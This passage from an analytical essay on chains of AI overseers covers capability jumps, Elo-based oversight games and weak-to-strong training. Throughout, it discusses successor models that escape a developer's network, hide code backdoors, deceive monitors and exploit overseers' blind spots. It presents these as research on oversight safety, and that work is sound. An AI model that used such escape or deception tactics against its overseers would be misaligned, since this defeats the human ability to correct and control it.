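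Wei and colleagues had already noted that strict scoring can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were improving even while their scores stayed near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't need a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too. LaMDA's jumps on several such tasks disappeared when they instead scored the probability it gave to each option.

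Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The paper is more cautious, saying that some claimed emergent abilities are products of the analysis, and it explicitly leaves open whether language models can have real ones.

### Whether the scoring explanation should reassure an overseer

An overseer often cares about the kind of outcome that all-or-nothing scoring measures. Suppose a successor could break out of its developer's network only by completing 20 steps without a mistake. If its reliability on each step rises from 0.90 to 0.97, the chance of a breakout rises from 12 to 54 percent. It doesn't help the overseer that the average number of mistakes falls smoothly from 2 to 0.6. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that the best metric arguably depends on what people care about.

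The scoring explanation is more useful for prediction. If developers measure how reliably a model completes each step, they may be able to predict the rise while complete successes are still rare. They can also measure very low success rates directly by letting a model try many times. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one such method, PassUntil, which uses smaller models to predict a model's chance of solving a given task.

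These predictions can go badly wrong if the steps aren't independent. Suppose the successor notices each failure and can try that step once more. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.90, it completes each step with probability 0.99 and all 20 with probability 0.82, compared with 0.12 without retries. Whether it gets a second attempt depends on the overseer, because one mistake may end the breakout if a failed step sets off an alarm. An overseer therefore needs to know both how often its successor makes mistakes and how well it recovers from them.

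### Jumps that survive better scoring

Later work has found jumps that don't go away under finer scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a study by Du and colleagues that compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Some abilities appeared only once the loss fell to a certain point, and "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, and inside models during a single training run.

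*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that partly supports both sides. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At each size they trained many models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced strict scoring with a continuous measure of error.

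Past a minimum size, the share of successful models rose gradually. Someone who trained only one model at each size could still see a sudden jump if one model happened to fail and the next largest happened to succeed. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5, after resetting part of it and retraining it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 10 percent MMLU questions, the version with 0.5 billion parameters relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions in only some runs, while the version with 1.5 billion did so in every run.

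This counts against the small-step premise, although the abilities in these experiments were very simple. If concealment behaved like long addition, developers could predict the odds that a successor would have it, but the successor would either have it or not. A model of intermediate size would have intermediate odds of having the ability, rather than half the ability. An overseer that had checked one successor couldn't assume that a second one, trained in the same way, would be equally limited.

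There is some evidence that pretraining loss could be a good guide to the capability gap between two models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on an earlier finding that models with equal pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even if their sizes and designs differ, as long as their pretraining data is the same. Loss is also easy to measure and falls predictably. But if an ability appears abruptly at a loss between the overseer's and its successor's, a small difference in loss can still mean a large difference in ability. The finding also covers only pretraining, and much of recent models' ability comes from later training.

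Abrupt jumps are only one reason abilities are hard to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39 percent). On the others, it jumped, fluctuated, got worse with scale or showed no trend. They think better methods may eventually make more of these tasks predictable.

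An overseer might also get advance warning of a new ability by monitoring its successor's internals. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny language models, differing only in their random seeds, and tried to predict when each would learn to continue a sequence that it had seen earlier in the text. A particular internal component has to form before a model can do this, and the order in which the models formed it predicted almost perfectly the order in which they learned the skill, typically about 975 training steps in advance, or 15 percent of the run. The best rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning.

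Howe then designed a language in which the same component was useful for something else. The warning now went off in all ten models that could not learn the skill. Requiring a second signal, from the model's behaviour, removed the false alarms. The method is promising, but it works only for abilities that researchers have anticipated and whose precursors they already know. To get such a warning about sabotage, they would first have to find out what forms inside a model before it can sabotage anything.

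### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented recent jump between releases is in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected organisations, which could use it to fix flaws in their software. Anthropic said the model was a leap both in finding flaws and in turning known flaws into working attacks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined these two abilities separately. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

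The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

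The size of the step depends on which model would have been the overseer. One candidate is Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. If Opus 4.6 was on trend, and a model two months later was seven months ahead of trend, the gap in exploitation was about nine months of normal progress, more than four times the actual time between them. The gap was smaller if Opus 4.6 was already ahead of trend, which is plausible because IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Opus 4.6 as a notable jump too.

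The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview was not a break in the trend given its larger size and the time that had passed, though developers' renewed ability to increase size was effectively a break in itself. If so, capability jumped between releases even though it grew smoothly with scale. That would help forecasters, but an overseer would face the same gap either way.

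*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it in ten. The ability may not be new, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time. The average number of steps that Mythos Preview completed would better show whether the underlying progress was gradual, but AISI didn't report it for this simulation.

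Anthropic also had a version from partway through the model's development that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The ability therefore passed through at least one intermediate stage, and a developer could have used that version as an extra link in the chain of overseers. Some people thought the jump was exaggerated because they had seen results for this version, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. An overseer that tests its successor only partway through training could underestimate the final model in the same way.

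A larger gap in exploiting flaws than in finding them would be somewhat encouraging. To secure the network its successor runs in, an overseer mainly needs to find the flaws, and it might be nearly as good at that as its successor. But two of Anthropic's partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, reported that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. An overseer that was worse at exploitation might find all of those flaws and leave them unfixed because each one looked harmless.

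A later pair of models is even harder to reconcile with the evenness premise. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 61.2 to Sol's 60.9 on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and 67.0 to Sol's 65.1 on its index for coding agents. But on a new test of writing exploits for flaws from the previous three months, Astra succeeded 39.0 percent of the time and Sol 5.5 percent.

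The metric explanation could account for much of this. If writing an exploit took 20 independent steps, per-step success rates of about 87 percent for Sol and about 95 percent for Astra would produce the gap. A general index built from other tests might also have shown a larger gap. But if developers had used these indices to decide whether Sol could oversee Astra, they would have expected Astra to be only slightly more capable, yet it would have written seven times as many working exploits as Sol.

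### FrontierMath: fast or abrupt?

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of about fifty research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5 percent when the set launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. Judged by those two numbers alone, the change would look far more abrupt than the one with Mythos Preview.

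However, many models came in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives the June 2026 scores for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
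| Best model in July 2025 | original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | corrected | about 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | corrected | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | corrected | 97.6% |

The largest step, from 38 to 75 percent, is partly due to a change in the test. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7 more in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If models could get no credit for those 19 faulty problems, the highest possible score on the original test was about 60 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent would then mean it solved a little over 60 percent of the sound problems, and GPT-5.5's 75 percent would be a moderate improvement.

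So progress across the industry was very fast, but not abrupt. The underlying ability may have grown more slowly than the test scores, because if most problems in a test are about equally hard, steadily improving models go quickly from solving few of them to solving most of them.

Fast progress can still become an abrupt jump if a chain of overseers skips models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was below 10 percent as recently as early 2026. If Anthropic had used it to oversee Fable 5 a few months later, the overseer could have solved few of the problems that its successor could. Some jumps don't require a new model. According to AgentWiki, a Google DeepMind system that coordinates several AI agents scored 48 percent on Tier 4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 19 percent. An overseer that tested only the model would have underestimated the system.

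### The sharp left turn and the case for continuity

Some researchers expect a much larger break than any of these. Nate Soares called it the "sharp left turn" in a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will begin to generalise to many new domains at once, while its alignment does not. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to survive and reproduce in small groups. Human abilities carried over to problems our ancestors never faced, such as going to the moon, but the "goal" of leaving as many descendants as possible mostly did not. If AI develops like this, an overseer's success with weaker systems is little evidence that it can oversee a successor whose abilities generalise in this way.

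*The Problem*, a 2025 statement by MIRI, the research institute where Soares works, gives two examples from Go. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, went from no knowledge of the game to better than any human in three days. MIRI similarly expects AI to far surpass people in science and engineering very soon after it first becomes useful there. MIRI also says that AI companies can predict little about what their next models will be able to do.

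The Go results are a serious warning for the start of the chain, where people are the overseers, but weaker evidence about the later links. The range between the worst and best professionals is narrow compared with the range of possible skill, so AI could cross it quickly while each version was only a little better than the last. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, so it always had an opponent of about its own strength.

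MIRI also grants that the first AI systems to scheme against their evaluators are bad at it. That would give an overseer a chance to encounter deception in a weak form first. But MIRI argues that observers see these clumsy attempts and conclude too early that there is nothing to worry about.

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for continuous AI progress in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that because many developers compete to build useful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse system before anyone builds an extremely powerful one. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He also questioned the analogy with evolution. Natural selection didn't favor chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so the huge gap in those skills between chimpanzees and humans doesn't show what happens when developers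 work on an ability directly.

The FrontierMath scores fit this picture well. But Christiano's argument is about the whole world over several years, and it allows for one model to be seven months ahead on one skill. It also doesn't guarantee that the slightly worse system will be the overseer. A competitor may own that system, or the developer may never have built one at that level. Someone can therefore agree with Christiano about the pace of AI and still doubt the small-step premise.

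Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy altogether. An animal learns a great deal during its life, but nearly all of it is lost when the animal dies, and its offspring inherit only slight genetic changes. Once humans could use culture to pass on what they had learned, knowledge accumulated and their abilities grew enormously in a short time. Pope argues that this was a one-off effect of removing an extreme bottleneck, and that AI training has no such bottleneck because it changes the model directly and developers keep the result.

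*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope's essay, objects that the essay misrepresents evolutionary history. Some other animals learn from each other but have not built civilisations, so culture alone may not explain the jump in human abilities. If nobody knows quite what caused the jump, it is hard to rule out a similar cause in AI.

Even if Pope is right about humans, his explanation suggests one way AI abilities could jump. Language models still lose much of what they work out during a task when it ends, unless someone saves it. If developers found a good way for deployed models to accumulate and share what they learn, abilities might grow quickly without a new training run, and an overseer's earlier approval would no longer cover the system in use.

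## How large a gap a chain of overseers can tolerate

Uneven and abrupt gaps matter only if oversight fails across them. The tolerance premise is that oversight succeeds when the gaps are small, and nobody can yet check this against real-world use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. The evidence so far comes from contests in which one model tries to get something past another and experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers.

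### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a two-player game. One language model plays the overseer, and the other, typically a stronger one, tries to deceive it or escape from it. They had 15 models play both roles against each other, and gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an adversary. If the overseer's rating is O and the adversary's is S, the overseer's chance of winning is

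p = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400)).

The overseer wins 50 percent of games when the ratings are equal, 64 percent when it leads by 100 points, 85 percent when it leads by 300, and 36 percent when it trails by 100. Its win rate changes gradually, with no point where oversight suddenly stops working, so anyone who relies on the tolerance premise has to decide how often oversight may fail.

These ratings apply to one game. To predict how other models would play it, Engels and colleagues relate a model's rating in the game to its general ability, for which they use its rating on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). They assume a straight line with a flat stretch at each end. Below some level a model is too weak to play at all, like a toddler who can't make legal chess moves. Above some higher level nobody can play any better, as in tic-tac-toe. In between,

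rating in the game = r₁ + m × (g − g₁),

where g is the model's general rating, g₁ is the level at which models begin to improve, r₁ is the rating of a model that can't play, and m is the slope. The slope puts a number on part of the evenness premise. If m is 1, a successor 50 points ahead in general is also 50 points ahead in the game. If m is 3, it is 150 points ahead.

Engels and colleagues first tried this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings did show a flat stretch, a rise and another flat stretch. A few models were far from the line, which Engels and colleagues attribute to the Arena ratings, since users may vote for a model for its style.

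### Mafia, debate, backdoors and wargames

They then fitted lines for four games that look more like oversight.

In the party game Mafia, five villagers, who act as the overseers, try to identify one secret killer among them. The killer eliminates a player each night, and during the day the remaining players argue and vote. Players in both roles improved with general ability, but villagers improved faster.

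The debate game lasts three rounds. The judge, who plays the overseer, picks the winner from the transcript without seeing the article that would settle the question. This design follows *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, one of two earlier studies that found stronger debaters can make a weak judge more accurate. In the new experiments, judges improved with general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed about level. One likely reason is that one of the two debaters always defends the truth, so a more capable pair both helps and misleads the judge.

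In Backdoor Code, the adversary edits a program so that it still passes a set of hidden tests but fails on one input the adversary chooses. The overseer then reads the code and decides whether it contains a backdoor. Adversaries mostly did badly because they couldn't see the hidden tests. But their ratings rose steeply with general ability while the overseers' ratings hardly rose, so a more capable model might be better at hiding backdoors than at finding them.

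Wargames is set at a fictional company that is close to building human-level AI. One model plays the company's AI, which tries to win trust and escape, and another plays its monitor. Every simulated month, each model sends five actions to a narrator, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which decides what happens and eventually which model has won. Overseers again improved faster than adversaries.

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to estimate how often a chain would succeed if its final system were 400 points above its first overseer in general capability. Each estimate assumes the best possible number of steps between the two.

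| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Adversary's rating as general ability rises | Success across 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | rises | about flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | rises faster | rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | almost flat | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises faster | rises | 9.4% |

The debate result is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a blog post on the same experiments, reports that success falls to almost nothing once the gap reaches about 1,000 points.

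Overseers had the steeper slope in three of the four games. A steeper slope helps an overseer when both sides improve together, but it doesn't do much for one that is 400 points behind.

A gap of 400 points is also very large. The general ratings listed in the blog post span only 274 points, from 1103 for a small Llama model to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o, so the estimates extrapolate beyond any pair of models that actually played. From Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rating rose by 85 points. The low success rates therefore suggest that oversight across several generations would be difficult, but they are weaker evidence about a single handover between neighbours.

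### When extra steps help

Engels and colleagues model each handover in the chain as one game. If an overseer loses at any link, the whole chain fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at its links:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Dividing a gap into more steps makes every link easier but also adds links that can fail. Which effect is larger depends on how well an overseer does against an adversary of the same general ability. Let A be the overseer's lead in the game when the two are equal in general. If both slopes are 1 and n equal steps cover a general gap of Δ, the overseer's lead at each link is A − Δ/n. For a gap of 400 points, this gives the following chances of success for the whole chain:

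| Number of steps | A = 0 | A = 300 | A = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 36% | 76% |
| 2 | 6% | 41% | 83% |
| 4 | 2% | 33% | 80% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 18% | 72% |

If overseers and adversaries are evenly matched at equal general ability, adding steps lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. However small the gap at each step, the overseer has at most an even chance of success, and each added step multiplies the chain's overall chance by less than one half. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case, and also in games that strongly favour the adversary. A slight advantage for the overseer may not be enough to change this. With A at 100, for example, one step succeeds 15 percent of the time and two steps succeed 13 percent of the time.

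Even with a huge advantage, the steps can be too small. As A grows, the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, or about 174 points per step. In the formula, adding more models than this makes the chain less safe, because every handover has an independent chance of failing the whole chain, even if the two overseers differ by only one point. If near-identical overseers tended to succeed or fail together, extra links would add less risk than the table implies.

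When the slopes differ, the overseer's lead changes along the chain. In Mafia, debate and Wargames, the overseer's slope is steeper, so later links are easier than earlier ones, and the best number of steps rises with the size of the gap. In Backdoor Code, the adversary's slope is steeper, so later links are harder. Two steps are best over a certain range of gaps, but adversaries eventually overtake overseers, and from that point a single step is best again.

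None of these success rates is close to what other dangerous industries have to achieve. Engels and colleagues mention that US rules require the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. The overseer would need a lead of about 1,040 Elo points at every link for a chain of four links to fail only 1 percent of the time, and about 1,840 for it to fail 1 time in 10,000. An Elo formula can't be trusted that far out, but these figures suggest that a comfortable lead is not enough.

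Defenders of the chain could reply that one game is a harsh test, because a real overseer gets many chances. If it has a 10 percent chance of catching each backdoor and its successor plants fifty, it has a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one. This reply is strong when the successor has to misbehave often and the overseer's failures are random. It is much weaker if the successor needs only one undetected escape, or if the overseer has a blind spot and misses all fifty backdoors for the same reason.

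### What the fitted lines leave out

When calculating a chain's success, Engels and colleagues assume that every model lies exactly on the fitted lines, but real models scatter around them. Critics of the evenness premise worry about models well above the adversaries' line, which are better at deception than their general ratings suggest. The slopes account for a whole ability that grows faster or slower than general ability, but not for a single successor that is unusually good at one thing.

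The blog post describes the Wargames fit for overseers as "much cleaner" than the fit for adversaries, so general ability was a better guide to how well a model could guard than to how well it could escape. Engels and colleagues tried to make adversaries' skill rise more clearly with general ability by limiting the number of actions and telling the narrator to be strict, but the results didn't change much. Some of the scatter around the fits may come from chance or from inaccurate Arena ratings of a model's ability. Later experiments on deception have examined the question more directly.

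A small example shows why the scatter matters. Take a chain with four links, in which the overseer leads by 300 points at each. It succeeds 85 percent of the time at each link and 52 percent of the time overall. Now let the successors become better at deception, so that the overseers lose 400 points of lead in total:

| How the overseers lose 400 points | Leads at the four links | Overall success |
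|---|---|---|
| No loss | 300, 300, 300, 300 | 0.52 |
| Spread evenly | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 0.33 |
| All at one link | 300, 300, 300, −100 | 0.22 |

The total loss is the same in the last two rows, but the chain's chance of success is a third lower when one link bears all of it. Compared with the even split, three links rise from 76 to 85 percent each, but the fourth drops from 76 to 36 percent, which more than cancels the gains. Under the Elo formula, an even split gives the best chance for any given total loss.

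Random variation in the overseer's lead from link to link does similar damage. If the lead at each link is equally likely to be 0 or 400 points, rather than always 200, the average chance that all four links succeed falls from 33 to about 25 percent. Variation helps when the overseer is 200 points behind on average, though such a chain will nearly always fail anyway. In that case, narrowing the gap at a link raises the chance of success more than widening it by the same amount lowers it.

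So a developer who knows only the average gap will tend to overestimate how safe the chain is. The size of the overestimate depends on how much the gaps vary, and the chain estimates don't include that variation.

Engels and colleagues list other limits. They prompted models to deceive because they couldn't retrain the many proprietary models in the study, and a model trained to deceive might be better at it. They also ran only single games and multiplied the results, but in a real chain one overseer's mistakes might affect the next, which could make errors grow or shrink. The Mafia results come from one set-up, and the slopes might be quite different with two killers, who could collude, or with villagers of mixed ability. The models are now old, so the exact percentages are probably out of date, though anyone could repeat the method with newer models. Engels and colleagues leave open whether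 scalable oversight will work in practice.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In these games the overseer only judges the other model. In most plans for a chain, each overseer also trains its successor, which may learn the overseer's mistakes.

The standard experiment on this is from OpenAI's superalignment project. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a larger model on those labels, errors included. Researchers usually call the small model the teacher and the large one the student. They stand in for the overseer and its successor. For comparison, Burns and colleagues also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, which showed how well it could have done. They then calculated

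performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where "ceiling" is the score of the copy with correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that does no better than its teacher has recovered none.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. Student models nearly always outperformed their teachers, which is surprising because training rewarded them for copying the teachers' labels. Burns and colleagues think the students had already learned a lot about the task in earlier training, and the labels mostly indicated which task to do.

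| Task | Share of the gap recovered | With a larger student and the same teacher | With intermediate models added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | over 20% even across very large gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | rises | small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | above 40% across small gaps, near zero with the weakest teachers | falls | clear improvement |
| Predicting which answers people prefer | usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | stays low | no improvement |

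The task in the last row is the closest to oversight. Developers train a *reward model* to predict people's preferences and then use it to train the assistant. If a student with a weak teacher learns only a tenth of what it could have learned about those preferences, good results on ordinary language tasks are not very reassuring. Recovery was poor even across fairly small gaps, which counts directly against the tolerance premise.

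The percentages can also make results across large gaps look better than they are. Recovering half of a 10-point gap leaves the student 5 points short of its ceiling, while recovering half of a 40-point gap leaves it 20 points short.

Burns and colleagues also tested a chain, placing two intermediate models between the weakest and the strongest and training each model on labels from the one before. In chess, this worked better than having the weakest model train the strongest directly, especially with the largest students. In early experiments it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences. They thought this made sense, because chess was the only task where recovery got worse as the gap grew.

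That explanation seems incomplete. Suppose a teacher scores 60 and three students have ceilings of 70, 80 and 90. If each student recovers half of the gap between its own teacher and its ceiling, they score 65, 72.5 and about 81. If the first teacher trains the strongest student directly, that student scores 75. Intermediate steps should therefore help even when recovery doesn't depend on the size of the gap. They may have helped so little because errors that one student has learned are easy for the next to learn too. But if students recover only 10 percent of the gap, the expected benefit is tiny, and preliminary experiments could easily have missed it.

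### Learning the overseer's mistakes

In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, students typically kept improving throughout training when the capability gap between them and their teachers was small. When the gap was large, they often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen every example once, because by then they were learning their teachers' mistakes as well as the task.

Stopping training at the best moment would have raised recovery by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on people's preferences. But Burns and colleagues needed the correct answers to find that moment, and an overseer wouldn't have them. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels captured only about a third of the benefit on the language tasks.

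Theoretical work has since found the same pattern in much simpler models. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed small image-recognition networks and found that, with plenty of data, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training but can lose the benefit if training goes on too long. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that a moderate number of teacher labels works better than a very large number. It cites a 2025 language-model study by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding more labels eventually wiped out the student's advantage, even when the gap in capacity was large. Additional supervision from a weak overseer can therefore make the stronger model perform worse.

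Burns and colleagues partly remedied this by also training the student to be more confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, typical recovery on the language tasks rose from about 25 percent to nearly 80. When the gap was small, though, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training, so it might not suit a chain of small steps. It also relies on the student's judgment being trustworthy. That is a reasonable assumption when the student knows more than its teacher about grammar or common sense, but if a successor might have the wrong goals, training it to overrule its overseer could be a very bad idea.

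More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that small models' errors may be hard for large models to learn. They warn that this may not carry over to people overseeing superhuman AI, because such a system will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and human errors may be very easy for it to imitate. Their experiments may also have been too easy, because pretraining had already exposed the strong models to human-level work on similar tasks. A superhuman model won't have been trained on examples of superhuman work, so its best abilities may be harder to bring out.

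### Supervision that is weak on one ability

Burns and colleagues measured one task at a time, but an overseer with uneven abilities would give its successor good labels for some abilities and poor labels for others. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) tested this case in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, using eight datasets that covered abilities such as mathematics, planning, reasoning about time and checking facts. Their models had 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and each labelled the training data for the next larger model.

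In one test, researchers replaced the labels for some abilities, such as mathematics, with labels from an even smaller model. In another, they removed those abilities from the training data completely. The student's other abilities hardly changed in either test.

If the abilities are this independent, a weak spot in the overseer doesn't spoil the rest of the successor's training, but good supervision on most abilities won't make up for poor supervision on one. What the successor learns about cryptography, for example, depends on the quality of its overseer's cryptography labels, and a high average over all subjects won't help.

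The experiment used ordinary skills and small models, though, so it can't show whether honesty works the same way. A model that learns to be honest about mathematics may become more honest about everything, or it may learn to be honest only where its overseer can check.

Zhou and colleagues also had a trained student relabel the data, then trained a second version of the student on those labels. The second version did worse than the first. This is like a chain with a step of zero size. They attribute the decline to overconfidence, since training on its own labels mostly reinforced the student's existing predictions, and those labels were less varied than the weaker model's. Like the Elo calculation, this suggests that a smaller step is not automatically safer, though for a different reason.

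An overseer may have fewer weak spots that its successor doesn't share if both come from the same model family. *CritICL* (2026) compared the mistakes of weak and strong language models and found that the most common kinds stayed in roughly the same order as models within a family got larger. The similarity between families was much weaker. This supports the argument that successive models from one developer share strengths and weaknesses. It also gives a developer who wants an even capability gap a reason to choose an overseer from the successor's family, despite their shared blind spots.

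### A stronger overseer or a weaker successor

A developer can make a gap smaller by using a better overseer or by training a less capable successor, so "smaller gaps are better" can mean two things. The experiments consistently support using a better overseer. Burns and colleagues found that, on language tasks and in chess, a given student recovered more of the gap when it had a stronger teacher, and Zhou and colleagues found that students did better with labels from larger models.

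The results on less capable successors are mixed. With a given teacher, a smaller student recovered more of the gap in chess, but a larger student recovered more on the language tasks. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found both effects when training models to follow human preferences. A 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a teacher of its own size than with a 1.5-billion teacher. But a 7-billion student with a 3-billion teacher also improved more than a 3-billion student with a 1.5-billion teacher, although both students were about twice the size of their teachers.

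The best result there came from a teacher and student of equal size, which seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues. Differences in method and task may be enough to explain this. Zhou and colleagues trained the student to repeat its own answers to questions with a correct answer, whereas the other experiment was about preferences and used a method designed to get a clearer signal from the teacher.

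There are theoretical reasons why a larger student might do better. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show that a student is more likely to beat its teacher if it learns something like the average of what such teachers would say, rather than one teacher's quirks. In some settings, making the student larger is enough to ensure that it learns this average. But averaging only removes errors that vary from teacher to teacher. If an overseer consistently rates a certain kind of flawed protocol as secure, the average label is also wrong, and nothing in the labels would lead a larger successor to correct it.

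A developer with a fixed successor to oversee should use the most capable overseer that can be trusted. The evidence doesn't show that holding back the successor by some given amount makes oversight reliable, and no single gap is safe across all tasks.

It also leaves out the case that matters most to critics, in which a successor learns from its overseer's ratings while trying to hide from the overseer what it is really like. That might happen in a real chain, but the experiments covered the two parts separately. The students in the training experiments made honest mistakes and had no hidden goals. The adversaries in the games tried to deceive their overseers, but no overseer trained them. Engels and colleagues suggest treating training on weak labels as another game with its own ratings, but they left that for future work.

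## Deceiving and detecting deception as separate abilities

Critics of the chain worry more about deception than about any other ability. With most gaps, the overseer can still trust its evidence. If a successor is far better at cryptography, the overseer can give it cryptography problems, see that it solves ones the overseer can't, and call for help. But a successor that is far better at deception can choose its answers to those problems, and its reports on its own work, so that the overseer draws the wrong conclusion. A deception gap therefore makes the overseer's measurements of all gaps less trustworthy, especially its measurement of the deception gap itself.

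### Ability, tendency and detection

A model's *ability to deceive* is how well it can mislead someone when it tries, and its *tendency to deceive* is how often it tries. The two can vary independently, so a skilled deceiver might never use the skill. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, draw this distinction and say that their experiments measure only ability. They also distinguish lying, which is deliberately saying something false, from deception, which includes true statements and actions meant to mislead, such as steering a conversation towards harmless facts. An overseer that checks only whether each statement is true would miss that kind of deception.

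Detecting deception is a separate ability from deceiving, and a model that deceives well may be poor at detecting. The auditor in the earlier example had trouble spotting forged invoices regardless of how well she could have forged one herself. Whether an overseer in a chain can catch its successor's deception depends on how the overseer's skill at detecting compares with the successor's skill at deceiving. Comparing the two models' deception scores can therefore be very misleading.

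Suppose an overseer has an Elo rating of 1500 for deceiving and 1400 for detecting, and its successor has 1550 for deceiving. The successor's deception rating is only 50 points above the overseer's, but it is 150 points above the overseer's detection rating, so the successor would get past the overseer about 70 percent of the time. The overseer's own imbalance accounts for 100 of those 150 points, which would remain even if the successor were no better at deceiving than the overseer.

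### Games with hidden roles

Researchers often measure both skills with party games that give some players a secret role. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a version of GPT-3 could not carry out deceptive strategies even in simple scenarios, while GPT-4 could. In a murder game called Hoodwinked, killers played by GPT-4 avoided being caught more often than those played by smaller models.

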